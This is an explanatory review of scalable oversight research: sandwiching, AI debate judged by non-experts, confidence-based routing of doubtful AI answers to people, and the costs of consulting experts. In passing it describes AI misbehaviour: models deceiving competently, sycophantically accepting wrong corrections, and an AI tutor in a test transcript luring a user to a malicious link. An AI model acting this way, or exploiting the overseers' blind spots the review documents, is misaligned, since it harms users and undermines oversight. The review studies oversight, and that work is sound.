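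GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answers were not much help. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. One participant researched every suggestion, found that the results agreed with the AI, and took this as confirmation. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and had clearer permission to research for longer.

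Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested and to lay judges. They also suggest the bias could arise when a supervisor only guesses what the AI's answer would be. Someone deciding whether an AI is trustworthy may assume it is, because it is so competent at everything else.

### Base rates and contradictions as signals

Participants in these experiments saw no confidence scores, but they had two other uncertainty signals. One was the researchers' statement that the AI was right most of the time. This was honest but didn't help participants find the wrong answers, much like the flat 84.5% confidence in the 200-question example. The participant who sided with the AI because it is usually correct was using this signal sensibly.

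*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's overall accuracy using people who cannot identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. The AI's wrong answers will match the ruled-out option about a third of the time, and its right answers never will. So if 10% of the AI's answers match, about 30% of them are wrong. A supervisor then knows roughly how many errors there are, but can identify only the ones that match.

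Contradictions vary from answer to answer, so they can point to particular errors. How much weight a supervisor should give one depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right on 75% of two-option questions, the odds are three to one in favour of its answer before the supervisor considers any contradiction. A contradiction makes the other option more likely to be correct only if contradictions are more than three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. That threshold rises to nine times for a model that is right 90% of the time and 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time. Weaker evidence could still justify asking an expert.

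Users can cause some contradictions themselves. Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed that their model readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones, so a person who challenges a right answer may persuade the model to abandon it. A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues' tutorial warned that their model was reluctant to contradict itself within a chat, so it told people to reset the chat. But a model may repeat its mistake in a new chat, as in the trivia test. Recchia and colleagues expect that simply looking for contradictions would fail against a model that has consistent false beliefs or deceives competently.

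### Stronger models and other tasks

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) repeated the comparison between people, models and both together on a larger scale. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and two models that newer ones have since surpassed, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. In the first sandwiching experiment, people with the model had done better than the model alone.

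People using Llama were no less accurate on mathematics than Llama alone. They sometimes noticed mistakes in its reasoning, which made up for the accuracy they lost by asking incomplete or ambiguous questions. Across all subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by an average of 25 points, but the gap was only 5 to 9 points when people used the models, so those working with GPT-4o lost much of the benefit of its greater accuracy.

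*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses when such losses occur. People who combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly would always do at least as well as they or the AI would alone, but people who ignore the overlap between the two sets of evidence, or trust the AI too much or too little, can do worse. A more capable AI can even make these people less accurate.

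Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 earlier experiments found the same pattern, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The second case applies to people who supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

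The pattern has exceptions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone got slightly over a third right, and always picking the best AI on the team would have scored about 75%. People on the teams gave an answer that differed from both AIs' answers only 7.7% of the time, so they mostly chose between the AIs' answers or kept their own when an AI had also given it.

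Non-experts can also do very well and still do worse than the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several models so that they could compare answers. The novices were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The comparison with experts therefore does not show that the novices supervised the models well, since they might have done better by accepting the models' answers.

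### Asking the supervisor instead

A supervisor can also err by giving an AI poor instructions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to this problem. Their system helps a non-expert specify a website by dividing the job into small decisions, such as how users should log in, and asking the person to choose or rank options. It takes each preference into account in later questions. The person can also reply that they don't know or don't care, so here the uncertainty signal goes from the supervisor to the AI.

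The researchers scored each specification by the share of the intended requirements it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 for ordinary conversation, an improvement of 54%. A Gemini coding tool that asked no questions scored 0.464, so part of that improvement came from avoiding ordinary conversation, which had made the specifications worse. The system's improvement over the coding tool was 19%. With GPT-5, the system scored 0.670, compared with 0.503 for conversation and 0.481 for a coding tool.

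Most of these results come from 37 test cases in which a language model played the non-expert and another language model did the main scoring. The researchers also hired one human non-expert for ten cases, and the specifications again improved as that person answered more questions. The results support using small, specific questions to find out what a person wants, but the experiment did not test whether the person would notice if the finished website failed to do it.

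## Debate experiments with non-expert judges

Supervisors in the sandwiching experiments had to find the model's mistakes themselves, and often didn't know where to look. In debate, a second AI looks for the mistakes, and wins if it persuades the judge that the first AI is wrong.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest version, a debate has four steps:

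1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to win.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed to one fact about passports, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

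A confidence score does not show which part of an answer may be wrong. In the spironolactone experiment, the bar showed that the answer was doubtful, but not why. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed to the source with "off-label use" in its title and explained the phrase, and a patient could have checked both.

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Suppose an AI makes a false claim about how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the opponent points out which one. After 30 halvings, the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems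 this way if both sides played perfectly.

Few real arguments divide so neatly, and the judge still needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In their small experiment, debaters revealed pixels of an image to the judge, a simple image classifier. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59% to 89%, but the debaters could not alter the pixels.

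### Early experiments found no gain

Early tests with people used human writers in place of AI debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid freelancers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. They were least accurate when they had only the story and most accurate when they also saw short extracts chosen by the writers but no arguments, so the extracts helped and adding the arguments did not. About a quarter of the judges surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments, but these judges were no more accurate than the rest.

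The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment, and let them abstain. The original scoring made abstaining the better choice for judges who were less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows the judges' decisions after the counter-arguments. All the judges could see the story and the extracts.

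| Arguments shown | When abstaining paid | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Below 60% sure | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Yes | Below 60% sure | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| No | Below 75% sure | 67% | 14% | 20% |
| Yes | Below 75% sure | 65% | 13% | 22% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Under the original scoring, judges who read them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right.

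The new scoring made judges more cautious, and the table offers weak evidence on whether they abstained on the right questions. Without arguments, the share of wrong answers fell by about 4 points and the share of right answers by about 8, so roughly a third of the extra abstentions replaced errors. With arguments, about half did. Reading both sides may have helped judges see which questions they could not settle. But the judges also had more practice by the time the scoring changed, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

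### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate did better when judges could not open the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters read the story and could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, the comparison procedure, the judge questioned a single adviser who had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

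Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 against 4.0 for consultancies. In about half of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Evidence is harder to hide in a debate because each debater faces an opponent. When GPT-4, an old model, replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage (78% against 80% for consultancy).

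The judges stated a probability for each answer after every round, so the experiment also measured how well they knew their own limits. Their score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates but −1.24 after human consultancies. People questioning a single adviser were right three times out of four, yet they would have scored better by saying they had no idea. The charge for extra rounds explains part of this. Confident mistakes were also very expensive, since giving 95% to the right answer scores −0.07 and giving 95% to the wrong one scores −4.32.

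The judges' final probabilities had a calibration error of 0.11 after human debates and 0.17 after human consultancies. After debates, judges were underconfident below 90% but overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A third of the mistakes in debates came when a judge stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond.

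In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got good results with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, since surpassed, and had it write 16 versions of each argument so that another AI could choose the most persuasive. Trained human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

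These judges were underconfident after debates, and their confidence helped identify their errors. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate, which implies that the rest were about 77% accurate. Setting aside the least confident third or so would therefore have removed about two-thirds of the errors. Unlike the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, these judges received no feedback after their initial training, which is closer to a real supervisor's position.

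The verified quotations may have been essential. In a test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could not quote the story. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges also lacked only access to the story, which they could have understood if they had read it. A patient who reads a pharmacology paper may still not understand it.

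### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjects people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI debaters and consultants. They had reference sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds.

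Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63% to 56%. Among sceptics, accuracy was about five points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not significant.

Debate also helped most when judges were unsure at the start. Among judges who began no more than 40% confident, 77% of judgments were right after a debate, compared with 56% after a consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. When these judges had started with the right answer, they abandoned it 12% of the time after debates and 41% of the time after consultancies.

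Judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and much worse after consultancies. When people with mainstream views started and ended with the wrong answer, their confidence in it rose by about 20 points in consultancies and 10 in debates.

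### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a non-expert's situation. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, and had no hidden text to quote from. Participants chose a statement, read or took part in a three-round exchange, and chose again. Of the 507 participants, 92 judged a debate on their own and 80 had a consultancy. Most of the others discussed a debate in a group.

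| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 57 | 73 |

After a debate, 21% of people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After a consultancy, nearly equal shares switched each way. The improvement among people who judged debates was statistically significant, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing. They ended with 53 of 92 right, which is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-percentage-point gap in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance.

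One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater mentioned Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The other denied that reliable supersonic aircraft existed, saying, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde can tell immediately that the second debater is wrong, but a judge who has never heard of it has only one debater's word against the other's.

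Consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, raised their confidence by 16 points without improving their accuracy. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so judges who answered 73 did not necessarily mean they had a 73% chance of being right. Still, their confidence rose more after hearing one side than after hearing two, even though they had less reason to be confident.

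Carro and colleagues also found that confident judgments after a debate were more reliable. They calculated this for a larger sample that included people who would later discuss the debate in groups. The table compares their result with that of Khan and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the other columns and overall accuracy.

| Experiment | Confidence required | Judgments kept | Right among those kept | Right among the rest |
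|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 75% | 65% | 94% | About 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | 85 out of 100 | 28% | 75% | About 56% |

When judges of the science debates were less confident, they were close to guessing, so their doubt was justified. Their confidence was less dependable, since one in four confident judgments was wrong. A supervisor who relied on the confident judgments would accept those errors and still need another way to settle the other 72%. Confidence can be even less reliable without a debate. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence before talking to an AI were wrong. This comparison is rough because their questions were different and deliberately hard.

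Combining judges' answers helped more than having the judges discuss the debate. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% of the time (45 of 72 groups) after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure only to 65% (47 of 72). When people discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

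The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked them. Any errors would matter in an experiment on whether people can recognise the truth, although they would affect both procedures.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. But in the experiments above, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good chatbot is usually right. Michael and colleagues chose this design because it gives debate and consultancy the same starting odds, and because it represents a worst case in which training on human approval has produced an AI that argues equally well for true and false answers.

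The choice greatly affects the comparison. In the COVID-19 experiment, people ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. These figures combine people who initially agreed with the consultant and people who did not. The next table applies those rates to AIs that are right more often, and assumes that people would be right after 70% of debates however often the AI is right.

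| How often the AI is right | After consultancy | After debate | Always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

Debate has the advantage only when the AI is right less than about 70% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than that, people do best by accepting every answer, as in the experiments with hedges.

Debate could still be the better choice when errors are dangerous. Suppose the AI gives 100 answers and 90 are right. At the rates above, people would accept about six of the ten wrong answers after consultancy and three after debate. But they would reject about 14 right answers after consultancy and 27 after debate. Debate would be better if accepting a wrong answer did at least about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This estimate probably makes debate look better than it is, because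 an AI's own mistakes are likely to be on hard questions, where an opponent may have more trouble exposing them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open consultancy, in which an AI argues for its own choice, and open debate, in which a second AI has to oppose that choice. The debaters and consultants were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. All the judges were also AI models, most of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

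In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. In open debate, it was much less likely to accept a wrong choice and slightly less likely to accept a right one. This is the same trade-off as in the calculation above. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, the judge was more accurate overall after open consultancy than after open debate, because the AI's choice was usually right. Kenton and colleagues agree that the 50/50 version of consultancy is probably a weak baseline. They also found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

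People have taken part in open consultancy, but in all the human debates described above, the experimenters assigned the sides. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 chose which answer to defend, and people who heard it and then did their own research were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone. Adding an opponent to that design would test whether debate improves on an ordinary assistant.

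Another possibility is that judges benefit from hearing both sides, whether or not the two sides respond to each other. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, so that neither side could reply to the other, the AI judges' accuracy did not change significantly. Reading arguments for both answers made Recchia and colleagues' participants warier but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. If replies add little, the experiments offer only weak support for Irving and colleagues' idea that an opponent exposes lies.

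### Why AI judges cannot stand in for people

Researchers can afford to test AI judges on thousands of debates, but these judges can check some objections that non-experts cannot. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges assess answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with a critic that was free to agree with the answers. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge verified its objections, for example by working through an input that would make a program fail. Someone who cannot program can't do this check, however clear the objection is. The researchers leave open whether the result holds for questions that a computer cannot mark.

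AI judges may also know the answer already. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that could be due to chance. People were right only 41% of the time before the debate, so they had much more room to improve.

AI judges are an especially poor guide to how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts as their human judges. After debates, the people were underconfident, while the model was overconfident. It sometimes reversed its decision when the order of the two answers changed, yet was over 98% confident each time.

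### Debating the confidence instead of the answer

A debate could also be about an AI's stated confidence, and one way to set this up is as a bet. The AI states a confidence q in its answer, and an opponent says whether q is too high or too low. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An opponent who says "too high" receives q − c from the AI, and one who says "too low" receives c − q. If the true chance of being right is p, these amounts average q − p and p − q, respectively.

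Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the AI says 95%, an opponent who bets that this is too high gains 0.35 on average. If the AI says 30%, an opponent who bets that this is too low gains 0.30. At 60%, neither bet gains anything on average. An AI facing a well-informed opponent therefore does best to state its true confidence, much as it would under a proper scoring rule. But the opponent needs a better estimate than the one stated. A copy of the same model that shares the AI's false belief about the answer would see no reason to challenge 95%.

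Someone must also establish c to settle the bet, which a non-expert cannot do. If the judge's opinion is used for c, the AI's best strategy is to predict what the judge will believe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a theoretical procedure for addressing this problem. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They then divide that claim the same way, and continue until they reach one that a judge can check. The prover's reward depends on the gap between the judge's finding and the estimator's probability. The procedure is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw. Like the prime-number example, it works only if the question divides into parts that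 the judge can check.

A human judge could also learn little from one outcome about whether a probability was honest. The opponent would have a stronger case if it could point to a record, such as 50 similar answers given with 80% confidence, of which only 31 were right. A judge with no knowledge of the subject could understand this record, though the two sides might still dispute which past answers were similar.

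In the human experiments above, the debaters argued about answers and only the judges gave confidence figures, so these experiments did not test a debate of this kind. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the judges' figures after each round and try to change them. A trial could instead have the AI state its confidence, let an opponent challenge it, and then ask the judge for a final probability. Comparing the Brier scores of the AI's figures and the judge's would show whether the challenge helped.

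## Studies that use AI confidence to choose what people check

Judges in the debate experiments, like the people who saw hedges or percentages, had to decide how far to trust each answer. In confidence-based routing, a program makes that decision from the AI's confidence figures and sends the doubtful items to people to answer.

### How the threshold works

1. The AI answers every item and attaches a confidence to each answer.
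2. The supervisor picks a threshold, usually by trying several on items with known answers.
3. The program accepts every answer with confidence above the threshold.
4. People answer the remaining items, and their answers replace the AI's.

Let r be the share of items that go to people, h the people's accuracy on those items and a the AI's accuracy on the same items. Compared with accepting every AI answer, overall accuracy changes by

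r × (h − a)

Routing therefore helps only if people's accuracy on the items they receive (h) is higher than the AI's accuracy on those items (a). This means the AI has to be less confident where it tends to be wrong, which makes a low. People must also not find the same items equally hard, or h will be low too. Routing can help even if people are less accurate than the AI overall.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

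*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing by AI confidence at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. A typical claim was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers voted on each sentence to establish the ground truth.

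This study used an AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human raters, whom the researchers had not selected for skill at fact-checking, could search the web. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. With a threshold of 62%, 280 sentences went to people. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI was right on 60.5%. The formula gives a gain of 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, raising overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is complementarity because the combination is more accurate than either people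 or the AI alone.

The gain depended on which sentences the program chose. If it had picked 280 at random, people would have scored about seven points lower than the AI on them, and the total would have fallen by about one point.

Because only the 280 doubtful sentences went to people, more than half of the AI's roughly 236 errors went unchecked. About 111 errors were in those sentences, and the other 125 were in the 1,638 sentences that no one looked at. Even if people had made no mistakes, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

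Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so their estimate of the gain is probably slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and the researchers found the gain again when they later collected new ratings. A more important limitation is that the raters, though not experts, could often check the answer, for example by looking up whether phosphorus feeds algae.

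### Evidence without a verdict

In the next round, nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, and a tenth group worked without help. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
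| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 70% |

The quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but people then followed the AI too often when it was wrong, which erased most of the benefit. This fits the earlier finding by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues that people caught the most errors when they had an AI's sources without its explanation.

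One group saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. When the verdict was wrong, this group did significantly worse than raters without help. The confidence scores were useful for routing sentences, but seeing them did not protect raters from the AI's errors. The scores gave raters little information because the routing program had already removed the confident answers, and the remaining scores were all similar.

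Another attempt to reduce overreliance, a bonus for accuracy equal to a rater's hourly pay, had little effect. Showing raters two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts prevented overreliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because raters ignored the long text.

The researchers then collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who had seen the quotations. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the routed total from 89.3% in the first round to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this increase, because the later round was open to people who had taken part before.

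A later round supports that suspicion, because routing still helped after people had practised but the AI's assistance no longer did. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing doubtful sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and adding quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74% to 70%.

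### Questions that people cannot answer either

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. The items included graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories, facts people can look up, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers dropped one set that was too easy for the model, chose their thresholds on 40% of the remaining items, and tested them on the other 952.

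| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routed by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on the doubtful items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the doubtful items, majority vote | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The 0.4-point gain is four questions out of 952, far too few to distinguish from chance. Three came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions meant to be answered with a web search, and one from the science set GPQA. Because people could correct the AI on only 8.9% of items, even a program that always chose correctly between the person and the AI would have reached about 78%.

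The last two rows of the table explain most of the difference between the studies. The fact-checkers beat the AI by 11 points on the sentences it doubted. The people in the newer study did slightly worse than the AI on the questions it doubted, so sending them all of those questions would have lowered accuracy. The best routing rules sent people only a small share of the items.

Participants in both studies could use the web, so permission to search cannot explain this difference. But the questions differed in how likely a search was to settle them. On the 20 doubtful test questions from FACTS Search, people's majority vote was right on nine and the AI on six, much as in the fact-checking study. On the 11 from Humanity's Last Exam, neither got any right. The scoring also made the fact-checkers' task easier. They chose among several labels, but the researchers counted each label only as "accurate"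 or "inaccurate", so a rater who disagreed with a wrong AI verdict was generally scored as right. Many of the other study's questions had more options or required a written answer, so people who correctly distrusted the AI still had to find the right answer.

Confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were wrong, though this depended on the material. Xu and colleagues report AUCs of up to about 0.8 for separating right answers from wrong ones on a sample of questions from eight sources, but only about 0.5, or chance, on the deception transcripts. Even the 0.8 may overstate how useful confidence was for choosing what people check. A high AUC can partly reflect low confidence on the hardest question sets, and people often cannot help with those.

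The researchers also showed people the AI's two likeliest answers to the doubtful questions, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. When the AI's first choice was right, people's accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19% to 25%, which could be chance, and they adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers mostly brought people up to the AI's accuracy by getting them to agree with it.

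A third method applied the threshold to parts of a question. GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was at least 80% confident about and left the rest to a person. This seemed to help with chains of facts that people could look up one at a time, but it failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions on topics such as weeds and ground cover, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

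### Confident errors that people could have caught

Routing can also fail when people know better than the AI, because they never see the errors it makes confidently. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for such cases in 3,957 items related to AI oversight. They compared majority votes of three people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which is now a leading model.

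People and Sonnet were similarly accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but often made different mistakes. Only people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A program that picked the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Routing items from Sonnet to people without AI help raised accuracy on the test items only from 67.0% to about 68%. The researchers also tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of human help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better of the two sources alone.

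One set asked whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People needed no expertise to spot these dangers. But one routing rule, which took the answer from whichever side had more internal agreement, people or Sonnet, missed 39 of the corrections people could have made on unsafe tasks. In those cases, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed on the wrong choice, and the rule broke ties in the AI's favour.

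Choosing by the type of question might avoid this problem, since it does not depend on the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using patterns from the study by Xu and colleagues. This scored about five points higher than the AI alone at spotting deceptive messages, but about seven points lower on questions about cultural knowledge. On average it was no better than the AI alone.

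Help from the AI also reduced the disagreement that routing depends on. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their majority vote was right on 21% of Sonnet's errors, down from 37%. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random and the assistant could not search the web, although Sonnet could on some sets. But the result agrees with the fact-checking experiments. People who are supposed to judge independently should probably see evidence, or nothing, before they see the AI's answer.

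### Experts, laypeople and automated checks

Routing saves a lot of human work. People would need about 420 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences if they worked at the speed of the raters in the first fact-checking round and gave the same average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The table shows the estimated work for the 280 doubtful sentences. Its costs are based on $15 an hour, which Shi and colleagues paid for a session they expected to last an hour.

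| Who answers the 280 doubtful sentences | Hours | Cost | Net errors removed | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople without help | 61 | $920 | 30 | $30 |
| Laypeople with quotations | 104 | $1,560 | 67 | $23 |

The first row probably understates the time required, since doubtful sentences are likely to take longer than average ones. Some of the 67 errors in the second row may be due to practice.

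None of these studies sent doubtful items to specialists and measured the result. An expert who was always right would remove all 111 errors from the doubtful sentences, but if the expert charged more than about $9 per sentence, each removed error would cost more than the $23 in the table. That is little for a specialist, since even the lay freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues earned at least $17.50 per question. For claims that a web search can settle, several laypeople with good evidence may therefore be more cost-effective.

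If laypeople do no better than the AI on the items it doubts, paying them to check those items removes no errors on balance, however little they charge. Paying an expert may then be worthwhile, provided the expert knows more than the AI. Xu and colleagues note that experts might have given very different results on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

An expert's fee also determines where the threshold should be. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gives the expected score from consulting an expert as

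a − c − w

where a is the expert's accuracy, c the fee and w the cost of waiting, all on the scale on which a right answer is worth 1. The AI should ask when its own chance of being right is lower than this. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, a fee of 0.10 and a waiting cost of 0.05, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 75%. If the fee rises to 0.30, it should ask only below 55%. This rule needs calibrated confidence, since an AI that says 80% when it is right 60% of the time will not ask often enough.

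Supervisors can let the AI decide when to ask for help, but models do not always weigh the costs well. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* found that models sought help even when doing so was certain to lower their score. This wastes an expert's time, though it is safer than not asking. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that telling models the costs of acting and escalating affected their choices only when the models reasoned at length first.

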